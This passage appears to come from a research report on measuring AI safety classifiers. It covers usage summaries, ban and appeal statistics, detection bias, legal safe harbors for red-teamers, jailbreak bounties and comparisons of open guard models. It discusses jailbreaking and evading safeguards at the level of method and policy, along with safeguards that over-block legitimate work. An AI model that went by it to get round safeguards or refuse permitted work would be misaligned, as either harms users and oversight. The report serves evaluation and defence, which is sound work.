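Developers release summaries of more recent use. In 2024 Anthropic introduced Clio, a tool that lets its staff study conversations without reading them. A language model briefly describes each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Software groups similar descriptions, and a model titles and summarizes each group. Clio drops groups with too few users or conversations, so that no published group describes a single person. Anthropic's Economic Index uses Clio to show which work tasks people bring to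 Claude. OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT use likewise relied on automated classifiers so that the researchers did not have to read users' messages.

A safeguards researcher can use such summaries to weight her own tests, rather than guessing how common each kind of question is. Suppose she finds that a classifier flags 0.5% of harmless chemistry questions and 0.01% of other harmless questions. If chemistry makes up 5% of traffic, the overall false-positive rate is about 0.035%. If it makes up only 1%, the rate is about 0.015%.

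The privacy protection also removes the rare cases she most needs to know about. Suppose a developer samples a million conversations and publishes only groups of at least 100. Anything rarer than one in 10,000 is then left out, and both base rates in the example above are far below that. A lower cut-off would keep more of the rare cases but make the people in them easier to identify.

Researchers need the text itself to answer several other questions. They cannot run a new classifier on a one-line description of a group, or check whether an exchange that is harmless under one policy would break a stricter one. They cannot follow a user across sessions to see whether harmless-looking requests add up to something dangerous. They also cannot tell which topics the developer's safeguards interrupt most often, unless the developer adds the safeguards' decisions to the summary.

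Clio's coverage is another difficulty. In 2025 Strauss and colleagues objected that it covered only people using Anthropic's own app and left out businesses that reach the model through the API. They point out that each business is responsible for its own safeguards, so much of the app's protection may be missing from their products, and that almost no published research examines how well businesses protect their users. If they are right, Clio's summaries described the better-protected part of the traffic.

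### How a flag becomes a label

Someone has to decide which of the logged requests were truly harmful, and enforcement records contain those decisions.

OpenAI described how it enforced its policies in 2024 in a report required by the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services. An automated system kept a history of each account's violations and sent warnings as they built up. People trained on OpenAI's policies typically identified the individual violations that could lead to a ban, and in-house experts checked their work. Banned users could generally appeal, and another person would review the case. When a classifier flagged an uploaded image as possible child sexual abuse material, OpenAI temporarily removed the image and a human moderator examined it. The moderator decided whether the image was illegal, broke only OpenAI's rules, or broke no rules. OpenAI reported illegal images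 to the authorities.

Records of enforcement reviews and appeals are the closest thing to ground truth for live traffic. The reviewer may see the account's earlier conversations as well as the flagged exchange, and an appeal can add facts that neither the classifier nor the reviewer had, such as proof that the user works in computer security. Overturned bans are especially valuable for training because each is a harmless case that looked harmful enough to get an account banned. Outsiders who write their own "harmless but suspicious" prompts have to guess what such cases look like.

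The records also link accounts to each other. PC Gamer's *Anthropic is loudly complaining about other companies using Claude* covers Anthropic's claim that three Chinese AI companies used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on the answers. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, and many of them may have looked like ordinary questions. Anthropic says it identified the companies through IP addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, information from industry partners. A researcher with the text of all 16 million exchanges but none of the metadata would have had trouble seeing that they were connected.

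Reviewers' decisions can still be wrong, and they depend on company policy, which changes. The main figure in the accuracy section of OpenAI's 2024 report is a 42% improvement in a new version of the moderation model. The underlying measure combines precision and recall across all thresholds and runs from 0 to 1, so a 42% improvement could mean a rise from 0.20 to 0.28 or from 0.50 to 0.71. The report gives no error rate for the human reviewers.

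### Bans, appeals and missing totals

Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans in each half-year. The counts below come from *Platform Security* (2025) and the August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026 editions of its successor, *System Trust and Reporting*.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Appeals per 100 bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 3.3 |
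| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 5.1 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 3.6 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 3.5 |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods. The increase could reflect more misuse, better detection, stricter enforcement, or far more customers. The page does not give the number of accounts, so readers cannot work out what share Anthropic banned.

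The counts also mix different offences. Anthropic lists three grounds for a ban: repeated violations of its usage policy, opening an account from an unsupported location, and breaking the terms of service. A student who signs up from the wrong country therefore counts the same as a criminal who writes ransomware. If most of the 11.4 million bans were for unsupported locations, the figure would be almost useless as a measure of dangerous use. The definition may also have changed, because the two earlier editions mention only the usage policy, while the two later ones add the terms of service and the list of supported regions.

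Appeals offer some evidence about wrong bans. Anthropic overturned 1,700 bans on appeal in the second half of 2025, or 3.3% of the appeals it received, and 42,000 in the first half of 2026, or 10.6%. If everyone who was wrongly banned in the first half of 2026 appealed and won, 42,000 bans were wrong, or about 0.4% of the total. If people who did not appeal were wrongly banned as often as those who did, 1.2 million were wrong.

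The true figure could fall outside that range, because reviewers may reject justified appeals and some appeals may concern bans from an earlier period. People who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal, which would bring the true figure below 1.2 million. But wrongly banned users with free accounts may not appeal either, since they may find it easier to open a new account than to fill in a form. Anthropic could narrow the range by having reviewers examine a few thousand randomly chosen bans that nobody appealed, but an outsider cannot draw that sample.

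Other published counts have similar gaps. For January to June 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US clearinghouse for missing and exploited children, but gives no worldwide total of bans or appeals. Anthropic made 15,079 such reports in the same period. OpenAI may have more offenders, more users, more image uploads or better detection, and outsiders cannot tell which from the two totals.

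The EU reports contain more detail, but they are hard to interpret. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* says the company files warnings under "suspension" and that one piece of content can produce several recorded actions. Adding up the suspensions would therefore overstate the number of people who lost access. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only certain features of Claude.ai, from May to December 2025, and notes that the required template does not always suit such a service. More data on ChatGPT may follow, because it must meet the law's strictest requirements by January 2027, according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

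Unusually, one figure has a denominator, but it measures revenue. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were violating its terms. On revenue of $33 billion in the first nine months, that is between $1.65 billion and $2.3 billion. The article says these customers probably include other AI companies that train models on Claude's answers. *Anthropic могла заработать до $2,3 млрд на нарушителях правил доступа к Claude*, in the Russian trade outlet Sostav, also lists unauthorised resale and use from countries that Anthropic does not serve. The revenue share cannot be used as the base rate of harmful exchanges, because a large customer can break the terms without asking for anything dangerous.

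### Misuse that nobody caught

According to the Sostav article, Anthropic also explained that it earned this money because detecting violators and blocking their accounts takes time, and they keep paying until then. Enforcement records are also limited by detection, since they contain only misuse that a classifier, an investigator or an informant has already brought to the company's attention.

In the earlier example, the classifier flags 900 of the service's 1,000 harmful exchanges a day. Reviewers confirm those 900, which become the labelled examples of harm. If the developer measures the classifier against those labels, its recall is 100%, because the 100 exchanges it missed have no labels. A new classifier that flagged the same exchanges would also score 100%. One that caught the missing 100 but missed 50 of the original 900 would score lower, although it caught more harm.

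WildChat lets outsiders see this effect on milder content. Zhao and colleagues ran two toxicity classifiers, OpenAI's moderation tool and the open tool Detoxify, on every user message. Detoxify flagged 8.12% of messages, the moderation tool flagged 6.05%, and only 3.73% were flagged by both. The researchers checked messages that only one tool had flagged and found that most were toxic. A labelled set built from the moderation tool's flags alone would have missed about 42% of the messages that at least one tool flagged.

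The overlap also gives a rough estimate of what both tools missed. Ecologists count fish in a lake by a similar method: they catch some, mark them, release them and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose that the two classifiers err independently and that all their flags are right. The moderation tool flagged 3.73 of the 8.12 percentage points that Detoxify flagged, or 46%, so its recall should be about 46%. Dividing its 6.05% by that recall gives the true rate:

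8.12% × 6.05% / 3.73% ≈ 13.2%

Together the tools flagged 10.46% of messages and, by this estimate, missed about another 2.7%. Because real classifiers tend to catch the same obvious cases, this method underestimates what they miss, though false alarms raise the estimate. A developer could apply the same method to its live safeguards, for example by comparing its classifier's flags with cases that investigators found by other routes, but outsiders have neither list.

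The detection method also affects what the records contain. Of Anthropic's 15,079 child-safety reports, 12,614 came from hash matching, which compares an uploaded image with a database of known abuse images. A classifier for new material produced 2,018. Known images may make up most of what people upload, but they are much easier to recognise. A researcher who took these reports as a sample of all such uploads would probably underestimate how much of the material is new.

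Reading a random sample of unflagged traffic would remove the bias, but this is impractical even for the developer. In the example, the 100 missed exchanges lie among nearly 100 million others, so a random sample of a million would contain about one. Insiders therefore don't know their classifier's true recall on live traffic either, at least for very rare harms. They can get a closer estimate by sampling exchanges that scored just below the threshold, or by checking what banned users did before their first flag. These methods find some of the missed cases, but an attack that the classifier scores low can escape them all.

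Developers also publish reports of misuse they have stopped. These are evidence that a given kind of misuse happens, and they can set a lower limit on its scale. *KI-Firma Anthropic*, a Süddeutsche Zeitung article about one such report from Anthropic, cites more than 151 million exchanges from over 3,500 fraudulent accounts between May and July 2026, or roughly 1.6 million a day, all aimed at copying Claude's abilities. This kind of misuse clearly has a far higher base rate than anyone supposes for misuse involving biological weapons, and a single figure for "harmful" traffic would hide the difference.

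The same reports cannot establish trends. Fraudulent accounts averaged several hundred exchanges each in the earlier campaigns that PC Gamer covered, and about 43,000 each in the later figure. The copiers may have changed their methods, or Anthropic may have become better at finding very active accounts and worse at finding quiet ones. Anthropic also chooses which cases to describe, and outsiders cannot independently check whether it blames the right parties.

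### The case for keeping the logs private

Developers have strong reasons not to hand over their logs. People ask chatbots about illnesses, marriages, debts and legal trouble, and they paste in other people's emails and their employers' documents. They do this to get an answer, and they haven't agreed to let strangers study the conversation. WildChat's users were asked for that permission and gave it twice. A company that published its ordinary logs would betray the trust of users who never agreed, and its business customers would also object to the exposure of their trade secrets.

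Removing names does not solve this. Zhao and colleagues used software to strip names, phone numbers, emails and similar details in ten languages, but WildChat contains 68. They also replaced each IP address with a hash, a code that is the same every time the address appears, and they warn that researchers could use the hashes to connect one person's conversations. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* used them this way for a legitimate purpose. Once someone's conversations are connected, a town, a job and a rare disease may be enough to identify them. In 2006 AOL released search logs with numbers in place of names, and reporters soon traced one number to a woman in Georgia through her searches. AOL withdrew the data, but others had already copied it.

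According to Süddeutsche Zeitung, Anthropic says that the developers of two rival chatbots, Kimi and DeepSeek, fed live conversations with their own users into Claude, including some that contained sensitive information. If that is right, Anthropic's logs include private conversations of people who were never its customers, who may not know that it has their words, and who could not be covered by a consent form for Claude users.

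Each additional copy of the logs also gives thieves and governments another place to look for them. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received 75 government requests for the content of users' data and disclosed data in 62 of them. In the first half of 2026, it received 146. A university that held a copy could face the same demands, probably with fewer lawyers and less experience in resisting them.

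Enforcement records are even more sensitive because they contain accusations. At a precision of 1.8%, about 98 of every 100 flagged exchanges are harmless, so a file of suspected weapons-makers would consist mostly of people such as students, novelists and chemists. Some of them could lose a job or a visa if the file leaked. The IP addresses and metadata that link the accounts in a fraud ring can also expose dissidents. The files also contain jailbreaks that worked, which other attackers could reuse.

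Strauss and colleagues, who want researchers to have controlled access to data from deployed systems, accept that disclosure could expose companies to lawsuits. Privacy is a much stronger reason to withhold raw text and account data than to withhold totals. A developer could state how many accounts it has, how many bans fall under each policy, and how many of 1,000 randomly chosen flags its reviewers upheld. None of those numbers would identify anyone, and from the last alone an outsider could tell which column of the opening table was closer to the truth.

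## Can outsiders test safeguards without being banned or sued?

An outside researcher who cannot see a developer's logs can still attack the deployed system and count how many attacks get through. But this requires making requests that the developer forbids. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited jailbreaks and other ways around safety guardrails. Every customer accepts these terms as a contract, and under them any breach of the company's usage policy is a breach of contract. The company can then close the researcher's account and, in principle, sue her.

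### Why a test looks like an attack

Measuring a classifier's recall takes many harmful prompts. If the classifier catches 80% of them and a researcher wants a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus five percentage points, she needs about 246 harmful prompts, and about 197 of them will trigger flags. In the previous section's hypothetical service, each dangerous account triggered 30 flags a day, so a system that ranked accounts by number of flags would place her well above the real attackers.

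Like an attacker, she would also reword prompts that failed, automate her queries, and perhaps use several accounts so that one ban did not end the study. The difference is what each will do with the answers, which a classifier can't determine from the text. Even the harmless experiment described earlier, with 192,000 ordinary queries, would leave about 96 mistaken flags on her record.

Account bans make strong safeguards the hardest to test. If three flags close an account, a researcher can send an average of about 15 harmful prompts before losing access when the classifier catches 20% of them, but only about four when it catches 80%.

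The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) reports that *MasterKey*, a study of jailbreak prompts, left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main experiment, partly because repeated failed attempts led to account suspension. The study tested Ernie only on a smaller scale. It reported no trouble testing chatbots from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, so enforcement apparently varied a great deal between companies.

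### Suspensions and threats up to 2024

Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, with Midjourney suspending the most. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers, so readers can't tell how many accounts the companies suspended or whether they had good reasons.

The case the paper does describe involves Reid Southen, an artist and one of its co-authors. He and Gary Marcus reported that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". According to the Copyright Office, Midjourney banned Southen twice after he first published results, and changed its terms to threaten legal action against users who try to violate other people's intellectual property. He opened two more accounts and finished the project, but Midjourney banned those as well and kept the subscription fees.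 Midjourney also warned in its terms that if a user's knowing infringement cost it money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

The Copyright Office gave little weight to the burden on Southen because he had completed his work. Longpre and colleagues put the cost of such suspensions at hundreds of dollars, which most research groups could afford. A ban would do more damage to a laboratory whose other projects depend on the same account. Southen's dispute also concerned copyright in images, so it is weak evidence of how a company would treat someone testing a weapons classifier.

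Nobody has a good estimate of how much research these rules prevent. Longpre and colleagues drew on informal discussions with people who had chosen to do such work, and they acknowledge that this leaves out anyone who was deterred. They report that some researchers pick milder attacks to avoid trouble, and that much of the work concentrates on Meta's Llama models, which people can run on their own machines, or on OpenAI's, where they describe enforcement as often lax. If that is right, the harms that production safeguards mainly exist to prevent are among those that outsiders are least likely to test. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) describes the companies' threat to ban researchers as implicit. Terms written against attackers can deter researchers even if the company doesn't intend to silence anyone.

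### Two kinds of safe harbor

Longpre and colleagues asked developers for two voluntary commitments, one about lawsuits and the other about accounts. More than a hundred researchers signed an open letter in support.

The legal safe harbor would protect anyone who does good-faith research, whether or not they belong to a university. Researchers would have to test only the systems the company put in scope, report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They could not disrupt the service or harm its users, and if they came across other people's data, they would have to stop and delete it. In return, the company would promise not to sue them and would waive its terms of service for the research.

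When Longpre and colleagues proposed their safe harbor, Meta and Anthropic had policies for security researchers that reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether research was in good faith. A researcher under such a policy is protected only as long as the company approves of what she did. The proposal would remove that discretion, so that she could defend her conduct in court if necessary. It covers only civil claims. A company cannot promise that prosecutors will ignore a crime, and in some places generating certain images is a crime whatever the reason.

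The technical safe harbor would protect researchers' accounts, since a promise not to sue is of little use to a researcher who has lost access. The paper suggests two ways to run it. In the first, a university or nonprofit reviews researchers in advance, gives them access keys that the company can trace to the institution, and takes responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for research on Meta's social media data. In the second, suspended researchers can appeal under published criteria, ideally to independent reviewers, and get their accounts back if their work was legitimate.

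Advance review is better for measurement because the experiment can continue without interruption. A researcher who wins an appeal after two months may find that the company has replaced the classifier she was testing. But advance review depends on which institutions the company accepts as partners, and Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that it could exclude the company's critics.

### Would attackers use the exemption too?

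Developers can object that a broad exemption would also protect attackers, since anyone can claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues agree that telling researchers from attackers is the hard part of a technical safe harbor. But they argue that a legal one would not help attackers, because anyone who broke the rules would lose its protection. This seems right, and the threat of a breach-of-contract suit is unlikely to deter someone trying to build a weapon anyway.

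The objection to protecting accounts is much stronger. Closing an attacker's account after he obtains dangerous instructions does not take them back. The classifier could stay on, since a tester needs protection only from the ban, but an attacker whose account the company won't ban can keep trying. A good safeguard can take many attempts to break. In the red-teaming of Anthropic's two-stage system with the probe, participants found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 queries.

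A few hundred prompts are enough for a useful estimate of recall, while finding a serious break in a strong system may take hundreds of thousands. A company could therefore protect a named researcher's account for a thousand queries while giving a would-be attacker little help. At the red-team rate, a thousand queries would produce about 0.005 high-risk vulnerabilities. Skilled attackers might do better, and the cap would have to apply across accounts. Long adversarial campaigns, which find the worst failures, would exceed the cap and still need a closer arrangement with the developer.

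### What anti-hacking law covers

The main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), allows both prosecutions and private lawsuits against people who use a computer without authorisation or exceed their authorised access. The Supreme Court narrowed it in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was entitled to use for his job. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because the database was open to him and his reason for using it did not matter.

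By the same reasoning, a paying customer who sends a model a forbidden prompt is misusing access she has, which does not violate the CFAA. Some doubt remains because the Court did not decide whether a contract alone can close part of a system to a user or whether that takes a technical barrier.

The legal risk is greater after a ban. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company had acted without authorisation when it kept accessing Facebook after receiving a cease-and-desist letter. Opening a new account after a clear ban is closer to that case than to *Van Buren*. To sue the researcher, the AI company would usually have to show at least $5,000 in losses, though it could count the cost of investigating what she did.

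In 2022, the Justice Department announced that it would no longer bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act over good-faith security research, according to CyberScoop. The policy does not stop companies from suing. It also covers only research on security flaws and vulnerabilities, so it may not protect someone who tests whether a chatbot gives discriminatory answers.

### The copyright petition

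Researchers also worried about section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits circumventing technical locks on copyrighted works. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress grants exemptions on the advice of the Copyright Office. Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption for research on bias in generative AI. HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, and the Hacking Policy Council, an advocacy group, asked the Office to extend the proposed exemption to research on other harmful outputs. The Justice Department's computer-crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to stress the value of such research. An app-industry association, two organizations that license disc encryption and a group of copyright owners opposed the petition.

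In October 2024, the Copyright Office recommended against a DMCA exemption for AI researchers. The *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024) records that the Librarian of Congress adopted the Office's advice in full. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* notes that the Office disagreed with the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which also advises on these exemptions.

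The Office accepted that the research was valuable and probably did not infringe copyright. It refused the exemption because it concluded that section 1201 was not what stood in the researchers' way. The law applies when someone bypasses a measure that requires information or a process, such as a password or decryption, before it gives access to a work. The Office went through the researchers' methods one by one:

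- **New accounts.** A researcher who opens another account logs in with valid credentials. Most district courts have held that this is not circumvention, even if the user has no permission. Breaking into the login system would be different.
- **Rate limits.** These require users to wait, and software that spaces out its queries is complying with them. The Office also doubted that switching between internet addresses would count as circumvention, though it had little evidence on the point.
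- **Jailbreak prompts.** A guardrail does not ask for a key, and a nearly endless variety of prompts will pass it. The system processes a jailbreak prompt in the same way as any other.

The Copyright Office concluded that the terms of service and their enforcement were what restricted the research. A lawyer for the copyright owners had made the same point at a hearing, saying that "the Office can't immunize researchers from terms of service violations and contract liability". An official stressed in an interview with IPWatchdog that the denial was not a judgment on the research itself (*Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024).

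The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* welcomes this reasoning. One of its two writers had argued for the exemption on behalf of the Hacking Policy Council, so the article isn't neutral, but its reading of the decision is fair. Researchers threatened under section 1201 can now cite the Office in their defence, but they still have no exemption, and a court could disagree. The reasoning doesn't apply to the CFAA, so opening a new account after a ban may be safe under section 1201 but risky under the CFAA.

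Another round of section 1201 petitions is under way. In April 2026, Help Net Security's *GitHub lays out copyright liability changes and upcoming DMCA review for developers* (2026) reported that GitHub was asking software developers which section 1201 problems to raise. According to the Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the Office sorted the new petitions into ten classes on 28 October 2026. Supporters have until 7 December to submit evidence. The announcement doesn't list all the classes, so it's unclear whether any of them covers AI research. A new petition would have to identify a research method that section 1201 prohibits, and even if it succeeded, the terms of service would still apply.

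### Bounties and disclosure in 2026

Some companies have begun to waive their own terms. OpenAI widened its safe harbor in response to an early draft of the 2024 proposal, adding "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although Longpre and colleagues found the scope still ambiguous. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) announced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard set of authorisations and legal protections for people who test AI systems. HackerOne's chief legal officer told CyberScoop that the new safe harbor builds on the Justice Department's policy and on the company's earlier safe harbor for security research.

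The framework gives companies a text to adopt, but it doesn't protect anyone from a company that hasn't adopted it. HackerOne's earlier *Safe Harbor* tells the two sides to consult common best practices if they disagree about good faith. This is fairer than letting the company decide alone, but disputes can remain open because best practice is much better established for stolen passwords than for jailbreaks. In 2024, researchers disagreed about whether to warn a company before publishing, and about whether to publish their prompts at all.

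It can also be unclear which flaws a company's policy covers. OpenAI invites researchers to report "vulnerabilities, bugs, or security flaws" and refers them to its bug bounty, which pays for such reports under its own rules. A flaw that exposes another customer's conversations clearly qualifies. A prompt that gets a dangerous answer past a classifier might not, and a researcher needs to know that before she starts. In 2024, companies' safe harbors mostly covered conventional security problems and left out jailbreaks. A high false-positive rate is even less like a conventional security problem, because it harms customers without helping an attacker.

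Some bounties invite people to attack the safeguards, as Anthropic's did for its classifiers. Participants get permission and sometimes a large reward, but they may lose the right to publish. When OpenAI offered $25,000 in July 2025 for a universal jailbreak of ChatGPT agent's biological safeguards, it put all prompts, answers and findings under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI had an obvious reason to keep a working jailbreak secret, but the agreement also covered failed attempts, so participants could not independently publish even how many prompts they had tried and how many the safeguards had stopped. A 90-day limit on secrecy, like those used for security flaws, would protect the company while it fixed the problem. Participants could then publish their success rates, though some biological details might have to stay secret for longer.

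Reporting a flaw to only one company can leave others exposed, because a jailbreak written for one model may work on a competitor's. A researcher who signs a confidentiality agreement with the first company may be unable to warn the second. She would need either an exception in the agreement or a shared body that could pass on the report.

### Verified access for legitimate work

Many researchers run into safeguards without trying to test them. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), found that coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex had made computational biology easier, but its interviews suggested that safeguards often restrict beneficial work. Interviews can't show how often this happens or how many of the blocked requests posed a real risk. Researchers in computer security and machine learning have had the same problem, as in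 *Permission Denied* and the dispute over Fable 5.

Developers usually respond by relaxing the safeguards for customers they have verified, as OpenAI does for security engineers with Daybreak Blue. The model will do much more for these customers, so the choice of whom to verify matters a great deal. Checks on identity and employment favour people who work at known security companies over students and independent researchers, who may have equally good reasons for wanting access. Longpre and colleagues reported in 2024 that applicants to researcher programmes sometimes got no reply if they had no contacts at the company, and that OpenAI's programme seemed easier to enter for people who knew its staff. They attributed this partly to a backlog of applications. Published criteria and a deadline for decisions would help, and would burden a company less than a general exemption.

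Researchers who study the safeguards themselves need an account that keeps the ordinary safeguards on and stays open when they set them off. Verified access doesn't meet this need, because under Daybreak Blue they would be measuring the relaxed configuration, while most customers use the ordinary one. With both kinds of account, they could send the same prompts to each configuration and measure how much the ordinary one withholds, as long as neither contract prohibited the comparison.

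## How far can open guard models stand in for the deployed systems?

Several developers have published the weights of their guard models, so researchers can study them on their own computers without risking their accounts. Anyone can read the models' scores, change the thresholds, retrain the models and share the results. It remains uncertain which findings would also hold for the classifiers deployed with a model such as Astra.

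### Open guards and tools

Meta started the best-known line of open guards in 2023 with Llama Guard, a small Llama 2 model fine-tuned on examples sorted into six categories of harm, and has since reached Llama Guard 4. Other open guards include Google's ShieldGemma, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, and WildGuard from the nonprofit Ai2. *Opir* (2026), which introduces a newer guard, notes that such systems are all language models fine-tuned to give a verdict in a fixed format, typically after reading a policy in the prompt.

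Guard models differ in how much users can change the policy they apply. ShieldGemma and WildGuard learned fixed categories of harm, and anyone who wants different categories has to retrain the models. gpt-oss-safeguard reads a policy supplied by the user and writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes it as an open version of Safety Reasoner, a tool the company uses in production and first trained by rewarding judgments that matched those of human experts. gpt-oss-safeguard is probably the downloadable model most similar to a deployed safeguard.

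ROOST, a nonprofit, publishes free software for the moderation work around a guard model. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*, OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox formed it in 2025 with $27 million. Its program Coop provides review queues and automatic enforcement rules, and Osprey applies rules to clear cases and helps staff investigate ambiguous ones. Columbia SIPA's *ROOST Announces Coop and Osprey* explains that ROOST bought Coop's technology from Cove to make it open source. A university could use these tools to set up most of a moderation department, but it would still need moderators and cases for them to review.

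### Training a guard on contradictory policies

*CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full account of how one guard model was trained. The researchers trained it on examples that contradict each other so that it would apply the policy it was given instead of a general sense of what looks harmful.

Suppose a post asks where to buy pills tonight. One policy bans both offers to sell drugs and requests to buy them, while another bans only offers to sell. The training data would include the post twice, labelled as a violation under the first policy and as acceptable under the second. A model that had only learned to associate pills with violations would get one of the two wrong.

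This works only if each policy gives a clear answer. The team wrote a policy, had a language model reword it without changing its meaning, and used an automated tool to label the same texts under both versions. Where the labels differed, people read the text and revised the policy to remove the ambiguity. They repeated this until the two sets of labels matched with an F1 score above 0.9. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1. The team then wrote stricter and looser versions, ending up with roughly 15 to 25 policies for some subjects.

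The guard is Google's Gemma 2 9B fine-tuned with LoRA, which adds a small set of new weights to a model and leaves the original ones unchanged. It reads a policy and a text and outputs a single token, 0 or 1.

CoPE scored an F1 of 91% on its developers' own hate-speech test, compared with 74% for Llama Guard 3. On Ethos, an outside dataset, the scores were 84% and 83%. The advantage almost vanished on data the developers had not labelled, so the first result may be due in large part to how closely the test matched CoPE's training.

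The method also leaves out some of the hardest policies. Chakrabarti and colleagues excluded criteria that depend on an author's intentions or on whether a claim is true, because readers would have to guess. When someone asks a model to write an exploit, a developer may mainly want to know that person's intention.

A guard that accepts a written policy won't necessarily follow it. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) added version numbers and committee notes to policies and found that 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts changed, mostly from safe to unsafe. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), Llama Guard often missed insults that the social network Bluesky's policy explicitly covered, while the general-purpose Llama 4 flagged them. A researcher who obtained a developer's policy and gave it to an open guard would therefore be testing the guard as well as the policy.

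### Thirteen guards in four languages

Some studies do test open guards and commercial moderation services on the same data. Meta's first paper, *Llama Guard* (2023), used OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective API as baselines. *Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial services and eight open guards on 1,341 texts in Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore, and on translations into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. The researchers labelled texts as harmful or not by a vote of three language models, which they had first checked against human judgments. The table gives F1 scores, multiplied by 100, for seven of the systems.

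| System | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B (open) | 79.0 | 82.5 | 84.3 | 83.3 | 82.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B (open) | 81.7 | 86.6 | 81.6 | 76.7 | 81.7 |
| Llama Guard 4 (open) | 60.5 | 54.2 | 65.9 | 73.8 | 63.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B (open) | 54.8 | 53.1 | 52.8 | 46.8 | 51.4 |
| WildGuard (open) | 78.9 | 68.8 | 39.0 | 2.3 | 47.3 |
| Perspective API (commercial) | 37.8 | 50.5 | 24.3 | 1.0 | 28.4 |
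| AWS Bedrock Guardrail (commercial) | 66.5 | 0.6 | 18.5 | 0.6 | 21.5 |

OpenAI's service averaged 51.1, Microsoft's 66.2 and Google's Model Armor 69.5. WildGuard's makers reported an average of 86.1 on English benchmarks, but the model must have caught only about 1% of the harmful texts in Tamil.

The two best open guards' lead over the commercial services may partly reflect how the test was built. About 22% of the original texts came from an automated search for sentences that fooled five guards, including Llama Guard 3 and the services of OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft. Building a test partly from a system's mistakes will lower its score relative to systems whose mistakes weren't used. This can't explain WildGuard's sharp drop in Tamil, because WildGuard was not one of the five.

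The guards also flagged some harmless text. "Jump down MRT track" is a common Singlish expression of frustration (the MRT is the metro), but most of the guards flagged it as a risk of self-harm. *Bielik Guard* (2026), by the makers of a Polish guard, reports that multilingual guards wrongly flagged about one in six Polish prompts. A deployed classifier could have the same weakness, and these studies give outsiders a reason to test for it and sentences to start with.

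### When two guards disagree

A finding from one open guard model may not hold even for another. *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares three systems on 258 counselling transcripts. OpenAI's moderation service flagged 2% of the material, ShieldGemma 1% and Llama Guard 3 28%. About 90% of Llama Guard's flags came from its "Specialized Advice" category, which treats some medical, legal and financial advice as unsafe. The other two systems have no such category.

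Llama Guard caught 34% of the harmful therapist responses. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on harmful and harmless responses, was 50.9%, which implies that it also flagged about 32% of the harmless ones. A flag was therefore almost no evidence that a response was harmful.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) found a similar split. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Qwen3Guard and another open guard, MD-Judge, had a kappa of 0.60, but Llama Guard's kappas with the two were only 0.30 and 0.34. The paper attributes the difference to the guards' categories, since Llama Guard's emphasize privacy and intellectual property.

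Guards with similar flag rates can still flag different answers. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), Llama Guard flagged 14% of answers on average and ShieldGemma 17%, but their agreement, measured by kappa, was just under 0.5. If those figures describe the same set of answers, both guards flagged only about four in ten of the answers that at least one of them flagged.

A guard also can't be called strict or lenient in general. *TRACE* (2026) found that ShieldGemma models blocked large amounts of safe content, but ShieldGemma flagged almost nothing in the therapy transcripts. Anyone using an open guard as a stand-in should repeat the experiment on several guards and check whether the result holds when they all apply the same policy. The second check is possible only with guards that accept a policy. Kim and colleagues tried giving each system another system's definitions and got no meaningful results.

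### Test sets that are half harmful

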